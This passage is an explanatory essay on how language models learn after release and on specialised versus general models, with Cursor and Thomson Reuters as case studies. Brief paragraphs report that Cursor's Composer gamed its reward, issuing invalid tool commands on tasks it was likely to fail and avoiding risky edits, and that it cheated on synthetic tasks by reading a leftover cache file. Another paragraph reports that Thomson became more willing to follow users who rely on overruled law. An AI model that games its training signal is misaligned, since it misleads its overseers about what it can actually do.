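| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | The full history | 18.9% | $18.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories retrieved by the program Mem0 | 22.4% | $18.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 15.6% | $14.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook updated after each task | 7.7% | $62.75 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats special memory systems. This holds for total scores, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieved memories gave a slightly larger gain. The series are short, with at most 120 tasks, so the history usually fits in the window, whereas an employee's history would not. In every case, the model captured less than a quarter of the improvement available. Asawa and colleagues also found that models often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong. A model would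 make the same mistake if it kept assuming the old finance director's limits after a new director arrived.

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) look more like office work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 series of assignments for 89 professional roles, including some in law. Each series has five levels, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. The agents' weights were frozen, but they kept their memories and skill files from one assignment to the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished all five levels in 23.3 per cent of the series.

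One failure ends a series, so these figures understate how well the system did on the work it reached. If its chance p of passing were the same at every level, it would finish all five with probability p⁵, and p⁵ = 0.233 gives p ≈ 0.75. That rate would produce an overall score of about 45 per cent, close to the actual score. A system that passes three-quarters of its assignments is useful, but it still needs a supervisor. The totals also don't show how much it learned, because the work differs at later levels.

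### What a contracts department could put in the window

The context window adds little to the general knowledge that a model brings to the contracts lawyer's work, apart from laws passed after its training ended. CL-bench suggests that models handle a stated rule better than an open question of judgement.

Skill files can supply part of a lawyer's professional skill. A good one would list the clauses to check, in order, and give an example of an acceptable liability clause. The 12.6-point gain on office tasks suggests such guidance is worth writing. But models still failed almost half the office tasks with the files, so a company can't turn a weak model into a competent lawyer by writing instructions for it.

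The context window, notes and retrieval work best for firm-specific knowledge that is written down. The model can read the company's playbook in full and search the archive for everything else, so it doesn't need to hold six months of work in memory. Its main weakness is that it may ignore or misapply what it reads. Someone will have to check its drafts until it follows the material more reliably, but the company won't have to train a model.

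When tacit knowledge can be written down, notes work better if a person writes them than if the model has to work out their content from experience. If the lawyer records that the finance director will accept a limit of one year's fees, a model can use that in its next draft. If she doesn't, the model has to infer the limit from corrections and outcomes, and in experiments so far, models have learned only part of what their experience could teach them. One advantage of notes over habits is that anyone in the department can read and correct them, for example by deleting the line about one year's fees when a new finance director arrives.

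## Can a model's weights absorb new knowledge after release?

A company could also try to train the finance director's limit into the model's weights. The model would then apply the limit to every draft without having to find the right note or use space in its context window. Weights can also hold knowledge that nobody can write down, such as the sense that a negotiation is about to collapse. But one workplace produces very little training data, and training can damage the model's existing abilities.

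### Why one correction teaches so little

Suppose the lawyer changes "two years' fees" to "one year's fees" in a draft, and the company trains the model on the corrected clause. The training program calculates how to adjust each weight to make "one" more likely at that point, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. A normal step is so small that the model will probably still write "two" next time. Hundreds of repetitions would make it write "one", but they would also change every other clause the model writes, because the same weights help produce them all.

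Javed told Sequoia Capital that companies such as Cursor avoid this damage by combining examples from a great many users. A contracts department can't do that. If the finance director corrected one draft every working day, six months would yield about 125 examples, spread over many different points. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel presents even the optimists as admitting that models in training need about a million times as much data as people to learn the same thing.

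In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model had not met in pre-training. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to invent answers rose linearly. They concluded that models get most of their facts from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

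Later work found damage to old facts as well. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model was pre-trained on facts about one set of people and then fine-tuned on another set. It quickly lost much of what it had learned about the first set and learned about the second more slowly. Mixing the old facts back into the training helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason for the invented answers: learning a new answer makes a model more likely to give it in unrelated contexts. A model trained on the finance director's exception for one irreplaceable supplier might offer a year's fees to everybody.

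### A small set of added weights

The commonest cheap method of fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of extra ones. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W + B × A

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, which is less than 1 per cent as many. A company can therefore store a separate set, called an adapter, for each department or user, and get the original model back by removing it.

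A model can still forget when the original weights W are frozen, because the adapter, while in place, affects the model's output on every task. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the publisher Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and that the models improved at the target tasks but got worse at others.

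### Training on documents and on rewritten documents

Continued pre-training gives the model running text to predict, as in its original training. Lorica reports that companies adapting open-weight models this way usually mix in general text to preserve the models' old abilities. The method works with very large amounts of text. Thomson Reuters used a mixture of 200 billion tokens, more than 50,000 times the 3.75 million that one lawyer's work might produce in six months.

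A model's weights absorb new knowledge poorly from a small amount of text. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters in 2025. Afterwards, the model got every detail right in only 9 per cent of its answers.

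This is probably because predicting a sentence teaches a model to continue it, not necessarily to answer questions about it. Developers therefore train on many versions of the same document, such as paraphrases, summaries and questions with answers, so that the model has to produce each fact from several starting points. Shenfeld and colleagues turned their articles into question-and-answer pairs about five times as long as the originals, and fine-tuning on these raised the score to 80 per cent. They didn't try paraphrases alone, so part of the gain may come from training on questions like those in the test.

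A company could train a model on questions about its playbook quite cheaply, since a model can write them. This would help less with the email in which the finance director wrote that one year was fine because no other supplier could do the work. A hundred versions of that email would still contain only one decision, so the model couldn't learn from them what the director would say if there were two possible suppliers.

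### Learning from what users accept

Cursor Tab, the autocomplete model for programmers, gets its lessons from the people who use it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it learns whether to make a suggestion at all. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer doesn't, and nothing when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p,

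expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion pays off only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance. Cursor's real reward also takes account of things like the size of the suggestion.

This kind of training, called on-policy, needs attempts by the current version of the model because the formula for the update is valid only for those. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and spends 1.5 to 2 hours collecting data for the next. The version it released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

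Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, all to predict which edit a programmer will accept. In March 2026 it extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle turns billions of tokens of real use into scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release. A cycle can take as little as five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often. These gains are worthwhile for a company with Cursor's traffic, but each update uses hundreds of times as much text as a contracts department produces in six months.

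Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A contracts agent that learned from its lawyer's approval could similarly learn to leave difficult clauses alone if she objected less when it did, and a single department would take much longer to notice.

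### The model as its own teacher

A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, relies on models learning far faster from their context window than from changes to their weights. Patel mentioned it as a way for a model to absorb a week's work. It uses two copies of one model, a teacher that can see the context (for example, a week of drafts and corrections in the contracts department) and a student that can't.

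1. The student receives a new task, such as a supplier's draft, and writes an answer without the week's context.
2. At each token of that answer, both copies calculate how likely every possible next token is, given the task and the answer so far. The teacher also takes account of the week's context.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If x is the task, c is the context, y is the student's answer and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the part of it before token t, the loss that training reduces is

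L = Σₜ D( P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The left-hand P is the student's set of probabilities and the right-hand one is the teacher's. D measures how far apart they are, usually by

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the student's answer has reached the point where it states the liability cap. The student gives "two" a 90 per cent chance and "one" a 10 per cent chance, and the teacher, which has seen the corrections, gives the reverse. The difference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. At most other words the copies agree and the difference is close to zero. The update therefore concentrates on the few places where the week's experience matters. (Shenfeld and colleagues found that swapping P and Q in the formula worked better in practice.) Patel contrasts this with training a model to predict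 the whole record of the week, which would teach it to recite the week.

Nobody has to grade the answer, because the teacher's probabilities provide the feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a built-in reward:

reward for a token = log P(token, with the context) − log P(token, without it)

A token earns a positive reward if the context makes it more likely. In ordinary RL, a grader gives one score for a whole attempt, whereas this method gives feedback on every token. It also needs only one attempt per task, so it could in principle be used for the negotiations that Patel says nobody can replay.

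The method assumes that the model draws the right lesson from its context. On one task, Shenfeld's model chose the correct software command 42 per cent of the time without a worked example and 100 per cent with one, so the model with the example was an excellent teacher. A week in an office is much harder to interpret than a worked example. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark of simulated jobs, models with their experience in the context window captured less than a quarter of the possible improvement, and a student is unlikely to learn what its teacher missed.

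The same test on the 2025 disasters compares self-distillation with the older methods. The indirect questions included which countries had needed international aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Some right, nothing wrong | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
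| No training, with the right article always supplied | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly improves on older methods of training facts into a model, but it still didn't beat giving the right article to a model that hadn't been trained on those facts. Training would help a company mainly when its search software can't find the article, or when the lesson isn't in any one document. Lorica gives the example of C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system doesn't appear in public training data. Retrieval alone produced a pass rate of only 11 per cent on its coding tests. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of leading models to about 60 per cent, but each response then took about two minutes.

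Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it quickly lost earlier skills. Self-distillation still led to some loss of older abilities, and it took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Where self-distillation fails

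The method depends on how well a model learns from its context, so it suits larger models. Shenfeld's self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. This is encouraging for the much larger models that companies rent, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting results at that size.

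Student models also pick up irrelevant habits from their teachers. Shenfeld's student model sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text, because its teacher had been given one. Ignoring the first few tokens in training largely solved this. It was harder to change a model's whole way of working, such as getting a model that answers immediately to reason in writing first.

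The method has a more serious weakness when new knowledge contradicts old. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, tested 20 versions of the method on two small models and five tasks, in 1,200 training runs. Some tasks extended what the models could already do, and others changed a familiar rule, such as by using base nine for arithmetic or turning the directions on a map by 90 degrees. On the tasks with changed rules, a student corrected on its own answers learned much less than one trained on answers the teacher had written. A student used to base ten writes its working in base ten, and the teacher may have little useful to add once the working has started that way. Patel mentions the related problem that after a student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from it, so the teacher's comments on the rest are of little use. He thinks having the teacher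 rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards would fix this.

A new finance director might reverse a rule the model has already learned. An earlier update may have taught it that one year's fees is acceptable for irreplaceable suppliers, and the new director may want three. Zuin and colleagues found that letting the teacher write the answers solved much of the problem with almost no extra forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning still taught the model the most on most tasks, but it damaged general abilities more. The best settings varied with the task and the model, so a company would probably have to find its own. It also couldn't judge progress by how strongly teacher and student disagree, because a larger disagreement doesn't necessarily make a more useful update (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, 2026).

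Companies are already using the method. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a long task in which the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One error among hundreds of steps barely affects the final score, so ordinary RL hardly corrects it. Cursor inserts a short hint at that step, such as a list of the tools that do exist, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint. Cursor did this before releasing Composer 2.5, on general programming work. Applied Compute, which trains models for other companies, applies the method to records of their agents at work. *Productionizing self-distillation methods* (Sallade and Scharfstein, 2026) lists some of the clues in these records, including retries, accepted edits and users' clarifications.

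### Practice in a simulated office

The shortage of examples might matter less if a model could make its own. In what Patel calls "dreaming", the model would build simulations from one user's work and practise in them. He compares this with the command in today's coding tools that summarises a long session, which uses little computing and changes no weights. A dreaming command would use huge amounts of computing to build a simulation and train the model in it. He thinks this could become a fourth way to use computing to make models more capable, after pre-training, RL and letting a model think for longer.

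The practice material for Composer 2.5 is probably the nearest thing to dreaming in a released product. An agent deletes one feature from a working program, leaving the rest running, and the model has to rebuild the feature until the program's own tests pass. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it did for the previous model. Composer sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor doesn't report how much of the improvement came from these tasks. The tasks also prepare a model for programming in general, whereas dreaming is supposed to prepare it for one user.

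Sutton and Javed support part of the idea. They object to simulations that engineers build, because only the engineers can correct them when the world turns out to be different. They want an agent to learn its own model of the world from experience and keep correcting it, so their approach would need real experience to keep the practice accurate.

An office is hard to simulate because it contains people. Cursor's engineers find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, even though they have many more examples of user behaviour than a contracts department could collect. A model could copy the department's word processor and files exactly and still have to guess how the finance director would respond. If it guessed wrongly, repeated practice negotiations would train it to negotiate to the wrong limit.

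### Separate weights for each user or firm

Patel wrote that nobody had yet seen models learn different things online for different users. Researchers have now built small systems that do. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that reads a person's past interactions and produces a LoRA adapter for them. Because this network had already been trained on many other users, it can produce a new user's adapter in one calculation, without further training. As new interactions arrive, the system updates a compact record of the user, and it produces a new adapter only when the current one no longer fits the user's recent behaviour well enough. This would be useful when a user's work changes, for example because a finance director leaves.

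On tasks such as tagging films and classifying news as a particular user would, a version of WASP that read each user's history all at once was right 74.2 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning a separate adapter for each user gave 64.8 per cent, putting the whole history in the context window gave 62.5 per cent, and the model without any history scored 55.7 per cent. WASP's advantage almost disappeared in writing tasks, where the overlap between its text and what the user had written was 0.370, compared with 0.358 when the full history was in the context window. None of the tasks was professional work.

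The approach also requires the second network to learn from many users first, a drawback these scores don't measure. To produce adapters for contracts departments, it would presumably have to train on the private records of many such departments, which few companies are likely to allow.

Other methods need less preparation but still depend on how much data each user supplies. The method in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers for each user and updates only those as feedback arrives. This worked for users with long histories, but users with only a few examples may also need updates to the weights that everybody shares. *COPE* (2026) reports that a model updated over 51 interactions kept its general abilities, though the users were simulated and 51 interactions is perhaps two weeks of work.

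Firms, unlike individuals, sometimes have enough data to train their own model for production use. To reduce errors in the restaurant menus published by the food delivery company DoorDash, Applied Compute built an automatic grader that followed DoorDash's quality standards and used it as the reward for training a model to correct menus. According to ZenML's *Automating Merchant Onboarding with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of low-quality menus fell by 30 per cent in relative terms, and DoorDash now uses the model on all its American menus. ZenML also reports that the shopping software company Shopify continually updates the weights of an agent that writes database queries, using experience from live use.

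A start-up called Trajectory, whose early customers include the legal AI company Harvey, is trying to update model weights regularly after release for many firms. MediaPost reports that Trajectory retrains its models weekly and wants to do so hourly, or after every interaction. By the time a week's records are used for training, the model that produced them has usually changed, so they are no longer on-policy. AI Engineer describes how Trajectory has adapted self-distillation to use these older records.

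| System | Who shares the learned weights | How often they change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Every user | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | In production |
| Cursor Composer | Every user | As often as every five hours | In production |
| DoorDash's menu model | One firm | Trained before its introduction | In production |
| Trajectory's models | Trajectory's customers | Weekly | In production |
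| WASP | One person | When the person's behaviour changes enough | Research |

The products that learn for one firm do narrow, repetitive work, which gives them plenty of similar examples. No published result shows a model becoming as good as an employee with the same experience after months of work in one ordinary office job, with its weights updated from that office's corrections alone. Even Cursor, which has more feedback than almost any other company, is still exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

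Updating a model's weights after release would also have to work better than giving a model with fixed weights a good memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent an external store of experience without changing its weights. When the agent learned only whether each finished task was right or wrong, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent with ordinary retrieval. When people also supplied corrections afterwards, it rose to 2.6 times the same baseline. The memory needed no training equipment, carried no risk of catastrophic forgetting, and didn't require repeating the model's safety tests after every lesson.

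Stored notes are also easier to correct than an adapter, which spreads each lesson over thousands of numbers along with everything else the model learned that month. The company could restore the adapter from before a mistaken lesson, but the model would lose everything else it had learned since.

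## How specialised models have fared against general ones

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan gave GPT-4 some of the same tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right on one set of questions about company reports, compared with the figure of about 43 per cent that Bloomberg had reported for its own model. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial agreements, but GPT-4 did better in most of the other comparisons.

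Bloomberg trained a model on one of the world's best collections of financial text, but GPT-4, which wasn't built for finance, did better at answering questions about company reports. These questions take careful reading and several steps of arithmetic, which a model can learn from any kind of text. GPT-4 was presumably better at both, and Bloomberg's extra financial text didn't make up the difference.

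### General models in medicine

Google had adapted one of its general models to medicine by fine-tuning it on medical questions, and the result, Med-PaLM 2, had some of the best scores on the standard tests. At Microsoft, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, took GPT-4, left its weights alone and changed only the prompt. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

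1. For each exam question, a program finds the most similar questions in a bank of practice questions and puts them in the context window with their answers.
2. GPT-4 writes its own explanation of each practice answer. Med-PaLM 2 had relied on explanations written by experts.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question several times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the program takes the consensus.

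With a prompting method called Medprompt, the general model GPT-4 got the best results up to that point on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, it scored more than 90 per cent and made 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialised model, or roughly 10 per 100 questions instead of 14. It needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, which could make 44 for one question. Nori and colleagues held back a fifth of each test until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part than on the rest, so its results did not come just from fitting the prompt to the questions.

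GPT-4 had help from the bank of practice questions, which showed it how such exams work. The tests were also multiple choice, which is very different from treating a patient. Still, the same three steps worked on exams in law, accounting and nursing, and none required training a model.

Specialised models did better when they were compared with general models of the same size. In *Specialist or Generalist?*, Shi, Su and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a Llama model with 7 billion weights, some on 10,000 examples of one kind of task and others on up to 52,000 examples of general requests. The specialised copies did better at every level, scoring 98.1 per cent against 91.7 at judging whether restaurant reviews were favourable, and 54.9 against 25.5 on a mixture of 756 sets of tasks. General training before specialised training helped most when specialised examples were scarce. With only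 2,000 of them, it raised accuracy on classification tasks from 65.4 to 71.3 per cent. Specialising a model therefore works, but the specialised models of 2023 were competing with general models whose makers had spent far more on broad training.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) compared three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two specialised products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 questions. The general models did better, and GPT-5 scored highest. Some of the questions came from HealthBench, which was made by OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5, so GPT-5 may have had an advantage. The clinical products aim to give doctors answers they can trace to current medical literature, which matters more in a hospital than in an exam.

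Microsoft continued the approach of Medprompt with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025). A general model plays several doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and question each other's reasoning. Using OpenAI's o3, the system solved about four in five hard published cases, far more than the doctors who attempted them. Its specialised part is a procedure that other general models can follow, so Microsoft can switch to a better model without retraining the system.

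### How Thomson Reuters specialised an open model

Most specialised models of 2026 are built on another developer's general model. The fullest account of one comes from Thomson Reuters, which launched a language model called Thomson in August 2026. In The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026), its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, says that news is less than a tenth of the company's business, which is mainly selling software to lawyers, accountants and compliance staff. The company's announcement describes the model's foundation only as open-source, but *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hron named Qwen in an interview.

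The technical report *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes work that began with Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights that Alibaba had already post-trained.

Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, first changed Qwen's values. Thomson Reuters owns a news agency and wanted a politically neutral model, but Qwen scored only 51.5 out of 100 on their neutrality test. The resulting intermediate model, Snowdon, scored 85.3, and the finished model, Thomson, scored 97.3.

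The next step was continued pre-training on the 200 billion tokens that Lorica described. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, the company and its partner DatologyAI chose them from a pool of 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own documents, such as case law, contracts and news. Another third came from rewritten versions of those documents, and the rest was general text to preserve the model's existing abilities.

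This training still damaged what Qwen had learned in post-training. Gentler training and LoRA reduced the damage, but the model then learned correspondingly less about law. Chen and colleagues did better by training hard and then undoing part of the change, with

merged weight = (1 − a) × weight before + a × weight after

where a is the share of the change they kept. If a is 0.3, a weight that had moved from 1.0 to 2.0 ends up at 1.3. They tried various amounts of training with various values of a. Heavy training with a small a beat light training on law and on general ability at once, once all the versions had been through the same post-training.

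After merging, they trained the model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the better one. Software made many of these tasks from existing documents. For example, it could take a guidance note on liability caps, write a question that the note answers, and use the note as the answer key. This is a cheap way to make training tasks for a company with a large library of expert writing.

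The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised legal research with the company's own search tools. Its answers were graded on whether each claim was supported by its cited source. During the first part of this stage, the share of claims with such support rose from 47 to 65 per cent in a smaller version of Thomson, and the share with no citation fell from 13 to 1 per cent.

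The project took three months from the first experiments with this Qwen model. The final training run used about 88,000 GPU-hours and cost less than $450,000, only about 1 per cent of the total development cost. Chen and colleagues put that total at about $40 million, including staff, computing and payments to experts. It covers two years, according to Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*. The team never had more than three dozen engineers and scientists, but Lorica notes that it could also call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, which few other companies can do.

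### Thomson's gains and losses

Chen and colleagues tested Thomson against its base model and seven models from other companies. The table gives scores out of 100 for Thomson, its base model and three of the others, including GLM 5.2, a general model from China with open weights.

| What they tested | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | Change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
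| Law, average of ten categories | 73.3 | 78.4 | +5.1 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Harvey's test of long legal tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 | 86.9 | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| Processing legal documents | 74.1 | 79.7 | +5.6 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Understanding contracts | 68.4 | 71.0 | +2.6 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | +3.2 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | +3.7 | 82.3 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
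| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | +5.8 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.5 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 56.0 |
| Robustness in legal questions | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 50.4 |
| Average of all categories | 73.0 | 78.5 | +5.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 77.2 |

Thomson clearly improved on its base model and roughly matched the best general model in the comparison. Its gain of 5.1 points in law is large for a training run at this price. But GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and which had no training from Thomson Reuters, scored only 0.3 points lower in law. Five of the seven competing models scored higher than Thomson on understanding contracts, the category closest to a contracts department's work.

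The training also helped outside law. Thomson's average over nine general categories rose by 3.2 points, although about three-quarters of that came from better handling of long documents. The company's experts wrote more than 11,000 test questions for 20 in-house benchmarks, because public tests leak into training data and rarely resemble professional work. Those are good reasons, but the company therefore chose both what to train and much of what to measure.

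Chen and colleagues name coding as the only domain with mild forgetting, but their figures also show losses in general factuality and robustness. Robustness combines two tests. One checks whether the model identifies when a legal question lacks an essential fact, such as which country's law applies, and Thomson improved on it from 52.7 to 57.9. The other checks whether the model refuses to rely on an overruled court decision when the user wants it to. If the combined score is a simple average, Qwen scored about 81 on this second test, Snowdon 33 and Thomson 63. The change of values probably made the model more likely to go along with its user, and later training only partly reversed this. For a lawyer, this could matter more than the loss in coding.

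Their research test, in which models write long reports from the company's databases, shows a similar pattern. The report highlights large gains from Snowdon to Thomson, but Snowdon had scored below Qwen. For legal reports, the score for claims supported by the cited source was 0.85 for Qwen, 0.71 for Snowdon and 0.83 for Thomson. The score for covering everything a good answer needs rose from 0.82 for Qwen to 0.87 for Thomson. So Thomson's reports were more complete than its base model's, but no better supported.

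### The model or the database

Thomson Reuters sells access to legal databases, and its model's results depend heavily on them. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) describes a briefing at which the company compared the model, Thomson, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The company's head of evaluation said Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" when all three could search only the web. Thomson came out ahead when they could search the company's own content. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* calls that lead narrow and puts Thomson about 15 points behind both rivals on factuality when it used the open web.

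Thomson Reuters (2026) concludes that training produces gains that access to content alone does not. The second comparison supports this, since all three models had the same content, but the extra gain was small. Practice with the company's search tools may explain some of that gain. A lawyer with the database and a good general model would probably get most of the benefit.

The company also ran a blind comparison of whole systems, in which 35 attorney editors compared pairs of answers to 2,009 legal requests. One answer in each pair came from Thomson and the other from a recent OpenAI or Anthropic model. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search the web. The editors preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 per cent of comparisons and the rival in 26 to 33 per cent, depending on the rival. They rated Thomson's answers as more complete and more useful,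 but hardly different in legal soundness. Thomson scored 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on soundness.

Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with a version that could search only the news, to see what the databases contributed. The editors preferred the full system for 57 per cent of legal requests and the reduced one for 24 per cent. That margin is about as large as Thomson's margins over its rivals, so the databases may account for much of its lead in the blind comparison.

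Outsiders have had little time to test it. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, told the company that Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude all correctly answered hard questions from a corporate tax class, but that he preferred Thomson's answers overall, partly for their links to treatises. This fits the blind comparison. On present evidence, Thomson gives fuller answers with better references, which saves lawyers time, but it does not get the law right more often.

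### Harvey, Cursor and C3 AI

Four days before Thomson's launch, the legal AI company Harvey announced its own model, Tenet. Harvey says it made Tenet by further post-training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, for long legal tasks. The training took two months on about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). Harvey had previously relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports. OpenAI is also an investor in Harvey.

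gmagazine reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unfamiliar tasks on Harvey's own benchmark as Kimi K3 did, a rise of 9 percentage points. Those two figures together mean that Kimi K3 completed about one task in ten and Tenet not quite one in five. On contracts, where Tenet led every rival, the rise was 2 points, or 20 per cent, which puts Tenet at about 12 per cent. These scores count a task only if the model meets every requirement. Chen and colleagues gave Kimi K3 83.7 out of 100 on Harvey's benchmark, presumably because they gave credit for partly finished work. A client could get a nearly complete document from either model, but a lawyer would still have to find what was missing.

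The programming company Cursor built its Composer model in a similar way. Lorica reports that Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after testing several candidates on their knowledge of coding and on the company's own code, and then trained the model in environments with tools like those in Cursor's product. Cursor still offers other companies' models alongside Composer.

C3 AI has the best reason of the three to specialise, because general models were either inaccurate or slow with its internal programming system. It has repeated its training for five generations of open models, and its model, Narwhal, handles coding, documentation and customer support for the company's products.

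For Thomson, Thomson Reuters had its own experts recreate the kinds of task that customers do, and for Tenet, Harvey used synthetic, public and expert-written data. Neither model learned from customers' own work, so both are specialists in a field and would have no more information than a general model about what a particular finance director will accept. Narwhal is closer to a model specialised in one company, but it learned software and documentation that C3 AI had already written.

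### When a specialised model pays for itself

A company that trains its own model pays a fixed cost in the hope of paying less for each use. If the project costs F and each million tokens costs s less than it would from a general model's supplier, the company breaks even after

number of tokens = (F ÷ s) million

If the saving were $2 per million tokens, Thomson would need to process 20 trillion tokens to recover its $40 million. 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Harvey, which serves more than 100,000 lawyers, processes 13 trillion tokens a month. A company with that much traffic could recover the money in about a month and a half if its own model handled all of it.

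But no company's own model handles all of its inference. Lorica reports that Thomson handles about 5 to 10 per cent of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. At Harvey's volume, that share would be 0.65 to 1.3 trillion tokens a month. The table shows how long the company would need at that rate. It also includes a guess of $5 million for retraining on a new base model, which covers a few months' pay for the same team and another training run.

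| Cost to recover | Saving per million tokens | Tokens needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $2.00 | 20 trillion | 15 to 31 months |
| $40 million | $0.50 | 80 trillion | 5 to 10 years |
| $5 million | $2.00 | 2.5 trillion | 2 to 4 months |
| $5 million | $0.50 | 10 trillion | 8 to 15 months |

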